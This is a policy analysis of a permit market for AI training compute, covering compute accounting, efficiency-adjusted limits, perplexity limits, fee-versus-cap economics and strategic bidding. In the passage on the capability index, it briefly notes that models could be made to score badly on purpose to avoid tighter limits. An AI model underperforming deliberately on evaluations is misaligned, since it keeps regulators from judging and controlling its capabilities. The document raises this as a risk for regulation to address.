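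Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a "massive shift" towards this method. OpenAI increased pre-training compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but only another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it soon retired. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis that major gains in capability were coming from more reinforcement learning. A market that counted only pre-training would now let a developer buy permits for a modest base model and then improve it with any amount of reinforcement learning.

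The usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens also misses part of this work, because it counts only the compute used to train on tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate the attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. A model with 500 billion parameters that generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts uses 10²⁵ FLOP, or one whole permit, before any training on them.

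The appendixes to Keep the Future Human contain one of the few published standards that try to cover everything. They define training compute as all computation whose result, if different, could have changed the model's output. This includes preparing data. If another AI model produced the data, the compute that went into that model counts too, and so on back to the point where a human significantly changed the input.

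The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act use a different rule for what compute counts. Suppose a developer trains a large model and then distills it into a small one. The large model writes answers, a program discards nine tenths of them, and the small model learns from the rest. The table shows how much compute each standard would count towards the small model, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

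| Computation | Amount | Aguirre | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the large model | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on the large model | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Training a separate model to score answers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Writing practice answers, including discarded ones | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training the small model on the remaining answers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning the small model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
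| Experiments that staff abandoned | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 49 | 8 |

Aguirre's figure is better for a ceiling, because the small model inherits much of what the large one learned, but it would be wrong for permits. The developer has already needed 40 permits for the large model, so if it owed another 49 for the small one, it would pay for the same 40 units twice. A permit market therefore needs two sets of accounts. One would count the computation each developer performs, once, to determine how many permits it owes. The other would track each model's cumulative total, which would be used only for the ceiling.

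Those accounts would still be incomplete when a developer distils someone else's model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. A company that did this would need permits only for its own training. It could not report an accurate cumulative total, because it would not know how much compute went into its rival's model. Models trained before the market opened would cause a similar problem, since their owners could keep building on compute that had needed no permit.

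Rules that suit a reporting threshold can be too loose for a market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Under the same rule in a permit market, a company could add 13 permits' worth of reinforcement learning to a 40-permit model without buying more permits, saving about $160 million.

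The margin of error matters more too. The European Commission lets developers estimate compute from their hardware with the formula

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the chips' peak speed and U the share of that speed they actually reach. Take 20,000 chips that run for 100 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If they reach 30 per cent of it, they use about 5.2 permits, and if they reach 10 per cent, about 1.7. Both values are realistic. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. An inspector who has counted the chips and the days still needs an accurate value for U.

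The Commission accepts compute estimates that are within 30 per cent of the true figure. An error of that size does not affect whether a model far above a threshold exceeds it. But for developer A, with 50 permits, it amounts to 15 permits, or $180 million. A permit market would therefore need compute use to be metered rather than estimated by developers.

### The experiments behind a model

Both standards leave out abandoned experiments. Aguirre exempts trials that people discard on their own judgement, and the Commission exempts research that helps a model only through the lessons staff draw from it. This is reasonable for a single model, but in a permit market it would exempt most of the computing that developers do.

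Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training text written by a model), basic research and unreleased models. Using documents from two Chinese companies' stock-market listings, they put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, over periods between mid-2024 and late 2025. The estimates have wide error margins.

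If OpenAI's percentage applied to FLOP and to all four developers, a limit of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP on final runs would leave about another 10²⁸ outside the market. The real figure would probably be smaller, because the percentage is a share of spending and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Some of the compute used for synthetic data would also need permits under either standard. Even so, the exemption is large enough to abuse. A developer could train five models of 20 units each, have its staff choose the best, and owe 20 permits instead of 100.

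Aguirre's exemption might cover fewer trials as developers automate research. It applies only if a person discarded the trial, so if an AI system chose which of the five models to keep, all five would count. But the developer could regain the exemption by asking an employee to approve the choice, and an inspector would struggle to show that the approval was a formality.

Requiring permits for all development compute would close this gap and be simpler to check, since an inspector would not have to decide which runs had contributed to which model. The government would have to set a much higher limit to allow the same final runs, and safety research would need permits too. The government could exempt small experiments, but developers might split larger ones to qualify. That is probably a smaller fault in a market meant to limit total compute than leaving out most of the computation.

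### Work that moves to inference

A developer can also need fewer permits by using more compute after training, because a model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can use much more compute for each answer. In the example market, this would reduce the developer's bill from 10 permits to a tenth of one, or from $120 million to $1.2 million. The developer would then pay more for every answer, so this would suit a few difficult and valuable tasks better than a free chatbot. A higher permit price would make it worthwhile for more tasks.

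Inference already takes a large share of the industry's compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported ratio of about one unit of training compute to four of inference. Epoch AI, using reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for inference. These figures need not conflict, because research and development includes far more than final training runs. If Anthropic's final runs took a tenth of that budget, as OpenAI's did, Anthropic spent between six and seven times as much on inference as on final runs. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

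A permit could count training and inference compute together. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms as a rough guide to capability, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. This may describe a single model well, but it cannot be used to count permits. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP has a base-10 logarithm of 26, while two runs of half that size have logarithms of 25.7 each, or 51.4 together. A developer who split the run would therefore owe almost twice as many permits for the same computation.

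Adding ordinary inference to the same total would not work well either. At the rate Bornstein and Bedi estimated, OpenAI's chatbot traffic alone would use about 100 of the 110 permits. A separate limit makes more sense, and Aguirre proposes one on speed. No model could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. This would restrict how much a system could do at once, but running the system for longer would get around part of the limit. A system running at a tenth of the permitted speed could still spend 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on one problem in a week.

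## Setting the limit while training becomes more efficient

A government that sold the same number of permits each year would allow more capable models each year, even if it counted the compute under every permit correctly, because developers keep finding methods that get more capability from each FLOP of training. Carbon permits don't have this problem, since a tonne of carbon dioxide will warm the planet about as much next year as it does now.

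### Effective compute

Researchers combine the amount of computation and the quality of the methods in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × training efficiency.

Physical compute is the number of FLOP that the chips perform. Training efficiency starts at 1 in a base year and doubles when developers need half as many FLOP to reach the same capability. Better algorithms and better data both raise training efficiency because they reduce the compute needed, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains.

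Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP a year and efficiency triples annually. If the government leaves the limit alone, effective compute rises to 3 × 10²⁷ after one year and 9 × 10²⁷ after two. To hold it steady, the government must set

limit after t years = 10²⁷ / 3^t,

which gives 3.3 × 10²⁶ after one year and about 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two. In the example auction, the 110 permits would shrink to 37 and then to 12. All four developers would have to share about a quarter of what A alone won in the first year.

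A fixed limit still slows progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Stopping the growth in physical compute would reduce that to threefold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a capability score based on many tests. The score rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and by 0.297 a year at constant compute as methods improve. To cancel a year of better methods, regulators would have to divide the limit by about six, which lowers the logarithm by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77. On these figures, halving the limit would lower the score by 0.116, and developers would make that up in less than five months.

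### Estimates of training efficiency

Tripling is close to several well-known estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three between about threefold and fourfold a year. Other recent estimates vary much more.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates of efficiency growth and got 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5 times. He was studying whether AI research could speed itself up, so he relied mainly on the falling cost of running models, and his figure is not quite the one needed to set a limit on training. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year, including the stages after pre-training, though its author warns that the number could change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". The table shows how far the government would have to cut a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP under each estimate.

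| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Range | Limit after two years (FLOP) | Limit across the range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Illustration above | 3× | – | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, leading models only | 9× | 3× to 40× | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²³ |

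Errors in estimating efficiency growth compound quickly. If the government assumed that efficiency would triple each year and it actually grew tenfold, effective compute after two years would be 11 times the target. If efficiency only doubled each year, effective compute would be less than half the target, and the government would have stopped a lot of training for no reason. The estimates are poor because companies keep their training compute secret, and because models soon score so highly on each test that it can no longer tell them apart.

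Cutting the limit might also make training less efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs in small experiments. Switching from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer used in modern language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If recent improvements also work best in large runs, dividing the limit by nine would reduce effective compute by more than nine times. Nobody knows how much more, because the largest of these experiments used about a billionth of 10²⁷ FLOP.

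Other efficiency gains also occur in small training runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7. A developer short of permits could still reduce the compute it needs by buying or building a better data set.

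Efficiency also varies between companies. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. A cut to the limit based on the industry's average efficiency would be too small to constrain a company like Magic and larger than necessary for its less efficient rivals.

### Anthropic's training compute

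On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that "Most of the Claude models we released this year" had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier. He said outsiders generally overestimated the company's training compute and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers begin at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶.

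McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Each of these models would therefore have needed fewer than 10 of the 110 permits in the example. Laws with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover the models based on compute alone.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the word "most" in the statement leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The statement also covers only models that Anthropic released, and leaves out failed experiments. McCandlish did not know what other companies used, though he believed Anthropic trained more efficiently than they did. There is no comparable figure for the year before, so we can't calculate how quickly efficiency is growing.

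Still, it fits with other evidence that the frontier can advance without larger runs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

backslashN saw the news as very bad for agreements that depend on watching large computing clusters. About 1,600 H100 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in ten weeks, a tenth of the number needed for 10²⁶. Each cut in the limit would force inspectors to look for smaller clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which the statement does not reveal.

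### A fixed price or a fixed quantity

The government could charge a fee for training compute instead of limiting it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches for a regulator that does not know firms' costs. A regulator that knew those costs could get the same result either way.

In the example of the four developers, a fee of $13 million per 10²⁵ FLOP would lead them to use 100 units of training, the same as a limit of 100 permits. If training turns out to be worth twice as much to each of them as the government thought, the fee keeps the cost per unit predictable, but they use 150 units. Under the limit, they still use 100, but the clearing price rises from $12–15 million to $24–30 million.

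Weitzman's condition for choosing between them depends on two slopes. Let c be how fast the value of one more unit to developers falls as they train more, and b how fast the harm from one more unit rises. With straight lines for both, the expected advantage of a fee over a limit is

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²),

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value of training. A fee is better when c is greater than b, and a limit is better when b is greater than c. Suppose the typical error is $2 million per unit, so σ² = 4, and c = 0.2. If b = 0.1, the fee is better by $5 million. If b = 0.5, the limit is better by $15 million.

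Many economists prefer a carbon tax on these grounds. Warming depends on emissions accumulated over decades, so each extra tonne in a given year does about the same harm. AI could be different if there is a threshold. Suppose a disaster becomes possible once total training passes 130 units. Developers would pass that point under the fee in the example, but the limit of 100 would prevent it.

But this works only if the government knows roughly where the threshold is. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 250 units, each extra unit in that range adds the same 1-in-200 chance of crossing it. Expected harm then rises steadily, so b is zero and the fee is the better choice under Weitzman's formula, even though the harm arrives all at once. Better training methods also lower the threshold. If efficiency triples by next year, a danger that begins at 130 units this year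 will begin at about 43.

Another argument for a limit is that a new training method could make compute both more valuable to developers and more dangerous. Under a fee, developers would then train more just when the government would want them to train less. The formula above leaves this out because it assumes that unexpected changes in value and danger are unrelated. Weitzman's fuller version shows that the case for a limit is stronger when the two tend to rise together.

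### How emissions markets have adjusted

The European carbon market has had too many allowances for most of its history. After the price crashed in 2006, the EU let companies save allowances from 2008 onwards, which should have kept the price above zero. Then a recession reduced emissions, and companies used cheap foreign credits. By 2013 they held about two billion surplus allowances, more than a year's worth of emissions, and the price had fallen below 5 euros.

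The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million allowances. In 2019 it started the market stability reserve, which adjusts the supply by formula. If more than 1,096 million allowances are in circulation, the reserve withholds 24 per cent of the total in circulation from auctions over the following year. If fewer than 400 million are in circulation, it releases 100 million. The price passed 80 euros in late 2021 and briefly exceeded 100 in February 2023, although sharply rising gas prices and tougher climate targets also contributed.

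The EU carbon market still had a surplus in 2026. Companies and traders had held 1,148 million allowances at the end of 2024, so the market's reserve withheld about 276 million between September 2025 and August 2026. The cap was falling each year by 4.3 per cent of a fixed baseline, with a one-off cut of a further 27 million allowances in 2026. With training efficiency tripling each year, a cap on training compute would have to fall by 67 per cent a year to hold effective compute steady.

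California had the opposite problem. In 1994, regulators around Los Angeles opened RECLAIM, a market in permits for nitrogen oxides and sulphur oxides. The early limits were loose and permits were cheap, so many companies put off buying pollution controls. During the state's electricity crisis of 2000, old gas-fired power plants ran much more than usual. Permits to emit nitrogen oxides in 2000 sold for an average of about $4,300 a ton in 1999 and more than $45,000 a ton in 2000.

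Companies could not use leftover permits from earlier years or install new equipment quickly enough, so emissions exceeded the limit. In May 2001 the regulators took the large power plants out of the market and charged them $15,000 for each ton above their allocation, which replaced a limit with a fee. A compute market could face similar pressure if a new product suddenly made training far more profitable. Politicians might struggle to defend a fixed limit while permit prices rose tenfold.

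Deadlines can also disturb the price. *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets* (Borri, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 2.8 million European registry records from 2005 to 2022. Companies had to hand over their allowances by the end of April, and they bought nearly 18 times as many, net, that month as in an ordinary month. After 2008, the price rose by an average of about 9 per cent in April. In a typical year, 37 per cent of companies did not trade. Borri and colleagues calculate that giving four groups of companies different deadlines would reduce the extra price in the deadline month by 58 per cent. Staggered deadlines would be easy to arrange for four AI developers, but a developer might find no one to trade with.

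### Price limits and saved permits

Many markets now limit the price as well as the quantity. In 2025, California's carbon market had a minimum auction price of $25.87 a tonne and a ceiling of $94.92. At the ceiling, the state will sell as many extra permits as companies need, but it must spend the money on equivalent emissions cuts elsewhere.

The government can set a minimum price for permits and still keep a hard limit on compute. Suppose training is worth only half as much as expected and the government will not sell permits for less than $8 million each. Developers then buy only 90 of the 110 permits, so total training ends up below the limit.

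A price ceiling with unlimited permit sales lets developers exceed the limit. Suppose instead that training is worth twice as much as expected, so 110 permits would clear at $24 million, but the government has promised to sell any number at $15 million. Developers buy 150, which is 36 per cent over the limit. California can try to offset its extra permits, but a government cannot undo extra training. A reserve of 20 permits, as in the earlier example, would limit the excess to 20 but could not guarantee the ceiling price.

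A company that pays the European fine of 100 euros for each missing allowance still has to hand over the allowance later, so the fine is not a ceiling in this sense.

Another problem with price triggers in AI is that more efficient training could raise the price of permits. A factory that finds a cleaner process needs fewer permits, which lowers the price, but a developer that finds a better training method gets more capability from each FLOP and so may well want more permits. If that demand pushed the price to the ceiling, the government would release extra permits just as each one allowed more capable training. With only four bidders, one developer's bidding choices could also move the price.

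Saving permits creates the same danger over a longer period. In a carbon market, saving is mostly helpful because it encourages companies to cut emissions early and leaves them spare permits for a bad year. RECLAIM might have avoided some of its crisis if companies had been able to save permits. But suppose A saves 20 of its compute permits from the first year while the government cuts the total from 110 to 37 and then to 12. In the third year, A's saved permits outnumber all the new ones. Because training is by then nine times as efficient as it was in the first year, those permits allow a single run with 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, more than the 1.1 × 10²⁷ that the government meant to allow the whole industry.

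The government could make permits expire each year, but developers might then rush into low-value training in December to avoid wasting them. It could instead reduce saved permits at the same rate as it cuts the limit, so A's 20 saved permits would become 6.7 and then 2.2. The effective compute they allow would then not grow, provided the government had estimated efficiency correctly. A could still save permits for several years and use them together, so the government would still need a ceiling on each model.

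### Steering by results

A regulator could avoid estimating efficiency by watching what models can do and adjusting the limit afterwards. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the Rosetta Stone paper, puts results from many tests on one scale, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. It also includes the effects of post-training. The best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Efficiency estimates made before then could easily have led a regulator to set the limit too high.

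The index has weaknesses as a guide to danger. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a small breach of any limit would be hard to prove. A rise from 140 to 150 may not add the same amount of danger as a rise from 130 to 140. Developers can also train their models for the tests, or have them do badly on purpose if a high score would bring a tighter limit.

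In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has never seen. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Log-perplexity is the average loss over all tokens, and lower is better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. The geometric average of the probabilities given to the right token was therefore about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 40 per cent for GPT-4.

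Pachocki suggested "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. He expected further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know what they would be. A perplexity limit, unlike a FLOP limit, does not loosen as pre-training becomes more efficient.

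The limit misses most of what happens after pre-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic published in its reply to Pachocki, with scores on a capability index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but that o3 is far more capable and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on the index. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that developers would put more effort into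 reinforcement learning, which he thought could be more dangerous.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, posted on the day of the proposal, David Manheim (Davidmanheim, 2026) also objected that companies split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are not comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. One company splits the passage into 130 tokens and reports 0.77 per token. The other splits it into 200 and reports 0.50. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second company and let the first continue.

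OpenAI employees quickly replied that this was easy to correct. Magic, for example, measures loss per byte of text, which is the same however a company splits the text. Manheim agreed that the proposal left room for an adjustment, but did not think other companies should have to argue for one to be treated fairly. The companies also test on different private text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

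Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because even a temporary slowdown would provide more time. They would add measures to stop companies from stockpiling better methods, because progress could jump if a company later broke the limit or a thief stole those methods.

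Requiring permits for experiments as well as final training runs might help by slowing the search for more efficient methods. The limit would have to fall faster if permits covered only final runs.

A regulator who relied on perplexity would also have to interpret sudden changes in it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. If so, a regulator who expected the new pace to last would cut the limit far too much.

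Both measures could help set the number of permits, but neither could replace FLOP as the unit of a permit, because scores cannot be added across developers. Suppose the government wants the best score on the Rosetta Stone scale to rise by 0.1 a year, but it rises by 0.3 with the limit unchanged. To remove the extra 0.2, the government would divide the next limit by e^(0.2/0.168), or about 3.3. It would have to test unreleased models too, or developers could hold back their best ones until after the review.

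### A limit that changes and a permit that lasts

Developers plan data centres years ahead and will pay more for permits they can rely on, but the government needs to be able to cut the limit when efficiency grows faster than expected. These aims conflict even if the government sells few permits in advance. Suppose it sells a tenth of each later year's 110 permits early, as in the earlier compromise. If efficiency triples annually, the limit should fall to 12 permits after two years, and developers will already own 11 of them.

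The government could buy those permits back, but it would have to pay most when training was most valuable. Alternatively, it could sell permits for effective compute and announce each year how many FLOP a permit covers. A permit for 10²⁵ FLOP today might then cover 2.5 × 10²⁴ in two years if efficiency doubled every year, or 10²³ if it grew tenfold a year. The government would keep control of the limit, but buyers would bear all the risk and have a strong reason to dispute the official efficiency estimate. Buyers would be in much the same position if the government sold each year's permits as shares of a limit it set later.

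A reasonable compromise would fix the FLOP value of a permit for the current year and let it vary for later years. The largest runs usually last three or four months, so a developer could finish one without a change in the rules. The government could publish the formula for later values in advance, as the EU does for its reserve, and limit how much the value could fall in any one year. That limit would reassure buyers, but it would let effective compute rise above the target in a year of very rapid progress.

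The law would have to authorise any such formula from the start. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to tighten the sulphur market in the eastern states by making allowances dated 2010 to 2014 cover half a ton of emissions each instead of a full ton. Earlier allowances kept their full value, which gave power companies a reason to cut emissions early and save their allowances. Under the Clean Air Act, allowances were not property and the United States could limit them. But in 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that this did not give the agency the power to devalue them, and the price fell sharply.

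## An auction with only a few bidders

The $12 million clearing price in the example depends on all four developers bidding what the permits are worth to them. A power company in a large carbon market has little reason to bid anything else, because its own bid hardly moves the price, but a frontier developer's bid could move it a lot. Strategic bidding could therefore change what developers pay and which of them get to train, though it couldn't break the limit, because the government never sells more than 110 permits.

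### How many developers would bid

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five American developers used for research, training and inference combined at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
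| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

An American auction would therefore have about five large bidders. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* counts six leading AI firms in China, so a joint auction by the two countries might have eleven. By contrast, the chapter on environmental markets in Lo and colleagues lists more than 9,000 participants in the European carbon market, 2,100 in China's, 680 in South Korea's and 400 in California's.

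Smaller companies would also need permits. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models from 12 developers that were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of one permit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, but only 14 to 16 a year using at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. Probably a handful of companies would buy most of the permits and the rest would want one or two each. The example exaggerates the concentration a little, since A wins 45 per cent of the permits and OpenAI has only 28 per cent of the five developers' capacity.

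The large bidders also do business with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, partly from Google. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. After a developer wins permits, the owner of the chips, who may also be a rival, could demand a higher rent.

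New bidders could appear, because the five developers probably used less than half of that compute. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculates that if the two started with a fifth of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years.

### Bidding for fewer permits

In the original auction, A wins 40 permits with its first bid and 10 more with its second, which offers $12 million each. A gains nothing from those 10, because it pays exactly what they are worth to it, but its second bid also sets the price of the other 40. If A bids only for the first 40, the other 10 go to B and the price falls to B's second offer, $10 million each. Economists call this tactic demand reduction.

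| | Honest bids | A drops its second bid |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing price ($ million) | 12 | 10 |
| A's permits | 50 | 40 |
| B's permits | 30 | 40 |
| A's gain ($ million) | 720 | 800 |
| B's gain ($ million) | 390 | 450 |
| C's gain ($ million) | 160 | 200 |
| D's gain ($ million) | 30 | 50 |
| Government revenue ($ million) | 1,320 | 1,100 |

The developers gain $200 million between them and the government loses $220 million. The $20 million difference is wasted, because 10 permits have gone to a developer that values them at $10 million each instead of one that values them at $12 million. If A knew B's offer, it could bid just above $10 million for its second batch, keep all 50 permits and gain about $820 million. But it gains nearly as much by dropping the bid, without knowing anything about B.

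The other developers can use the same strategy. Suppose A bids for 50 permits and B, C and D bid only for their first batches. Their bids total exactly 110 permits, so no bid loses. If the rules set the price at the highest losing bid, all the permits are free. No developer has a reason to bid for more. To win more permits, B would have to outbid A's offer of $12 million, and it would then pay $12 million for every permit it held. Robert Wilson showed in 1979 that single-price auctions can settle far below the competitive price in this way, even with many bidders (discussed in Montero 2009, *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*). The bidders don't need a secret agreement, though with only four of them it is easier for each to guess what the others will do.

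A price of zero would also wrongly suggest to the government that the limit was restraining nobody, when the developers would like 50 more permits than exist. Any rule that adjusts the limit according to the price would then set it wrongly.

Montero describes a bolder tactic, in which a large firm skips the auction and buys permits from the winners afterwards. If A did this, the other three would want only 100 permits and get them for nothing. A could then offer $10 million each for the 40 permits they value least. It would gain $800 million again, but would pay its rivals instead of the treasury. Montero's version relies on many small sellers that accept the market price, but B, C and D would know that A badly needed permits and could demand much more, so A would probably rather bid.

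### Bidding to keep a rival out

A large developer might also bid too high. Suppose A raises its offer for its last 20 permits from $12 million to $17 million each to keep them from its rivals. It now outbids D, which offered $15 million. A wins 60 permits, B 30, C 20 and D none. If the rules set the price at the lowest winning bid, the price is $17 million per permit.

This is expensive for A, which pays the higher price on all 60 permits. They cost it $1,020 million and are worth $1,440 million to it for training, so its gain falls from $720 million to $420 million. A would do this only if keeping D out for a year were worth more than $300 million to it. The example's prices are invented, but $300 million is not much money in this industry. Anthropic's bill for chips and other infrastructure was almost $10 billion in three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

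B and C are also worse off, since they pay $150 million and $100 million more for the same permits as before. The government's revenue rises to $1,870 million. D would have got more value from the 10 permits than A does, but an official who looked only at the price and the revenue would call the auction a great success.

The main argument for trading permits is weaker when developers bid to beat each other. A factory bids high for a pollution permit because cutting its emissions would be expensive, so its bid measures the fuel, equipment and labour that society saves by letting it pollute. A developer may bid high because it expects to build a model that customers will value, but also because it expects to take customers from a rival or reach some important capability first. Those last two gains are at least partly the rival's losses, and the auctioneer can't tell from a bid how much of it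 reflects each kind of value. The more a developer believes that the leader will win everything, the less its bid indicates how useful its training would be to anyone else.

Economists have studied a similar tactic, raising rivals' costs, in pollution markets. In 1989 Misiolek and Elder argued that a large firm might buy extra permits, or sell fewer, to make production more expensive for its competitors. Montero doubts that this would show up clearly in trading data. In his numerical example, other effects cancel it out and the large firm trades the same number of permits as before, although he notes that this depends partly on the numbers he chose. The firms in his model want to sell more of an ordinary product and are not racing for a lead that might be hard to win back.

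### Who holds the permits first

A large firm can also move the price of permits outside an auction. The classic analysis is Hahn's *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, a 1982 working paper published in 1984. In Hahn's model, one large firm trades with many small ones that accept the market price, and all of them receive their permits free.

If the large firm sells x permits at a price p(x), it makes the most money when

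p(x) + x × p′(x) = value to the firm of the last permit it keeps.

Here p′(x) is the change in price when the firm sells one more permit. It is negative because the small firms will buy more only at a lower price. Because the firm receives that lower price on every permit it sells, it stops selling while others would still pay more for a permit than it is worth to the firm. The formula also covers purchases, for which x is negative. The extra term is zero only when x is zero.

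For example, suppose there are 90 permits. The first is worth $90 million to the large firm, and each further one is worth $1 million less than the one before. The small firms, taken together, value permits the same way. In a competitive market, each side would get 45 permits, and the price would be $45 million per permit.

| Free permits the large firm receives | What it does | Price ($ million) |
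|---|---|---|
| 90 | Sells 30 instead of 45 | 60 |
| 45 | Does not trade | 45 |
| 0 | Buys 30 instead of 45 | 30 |

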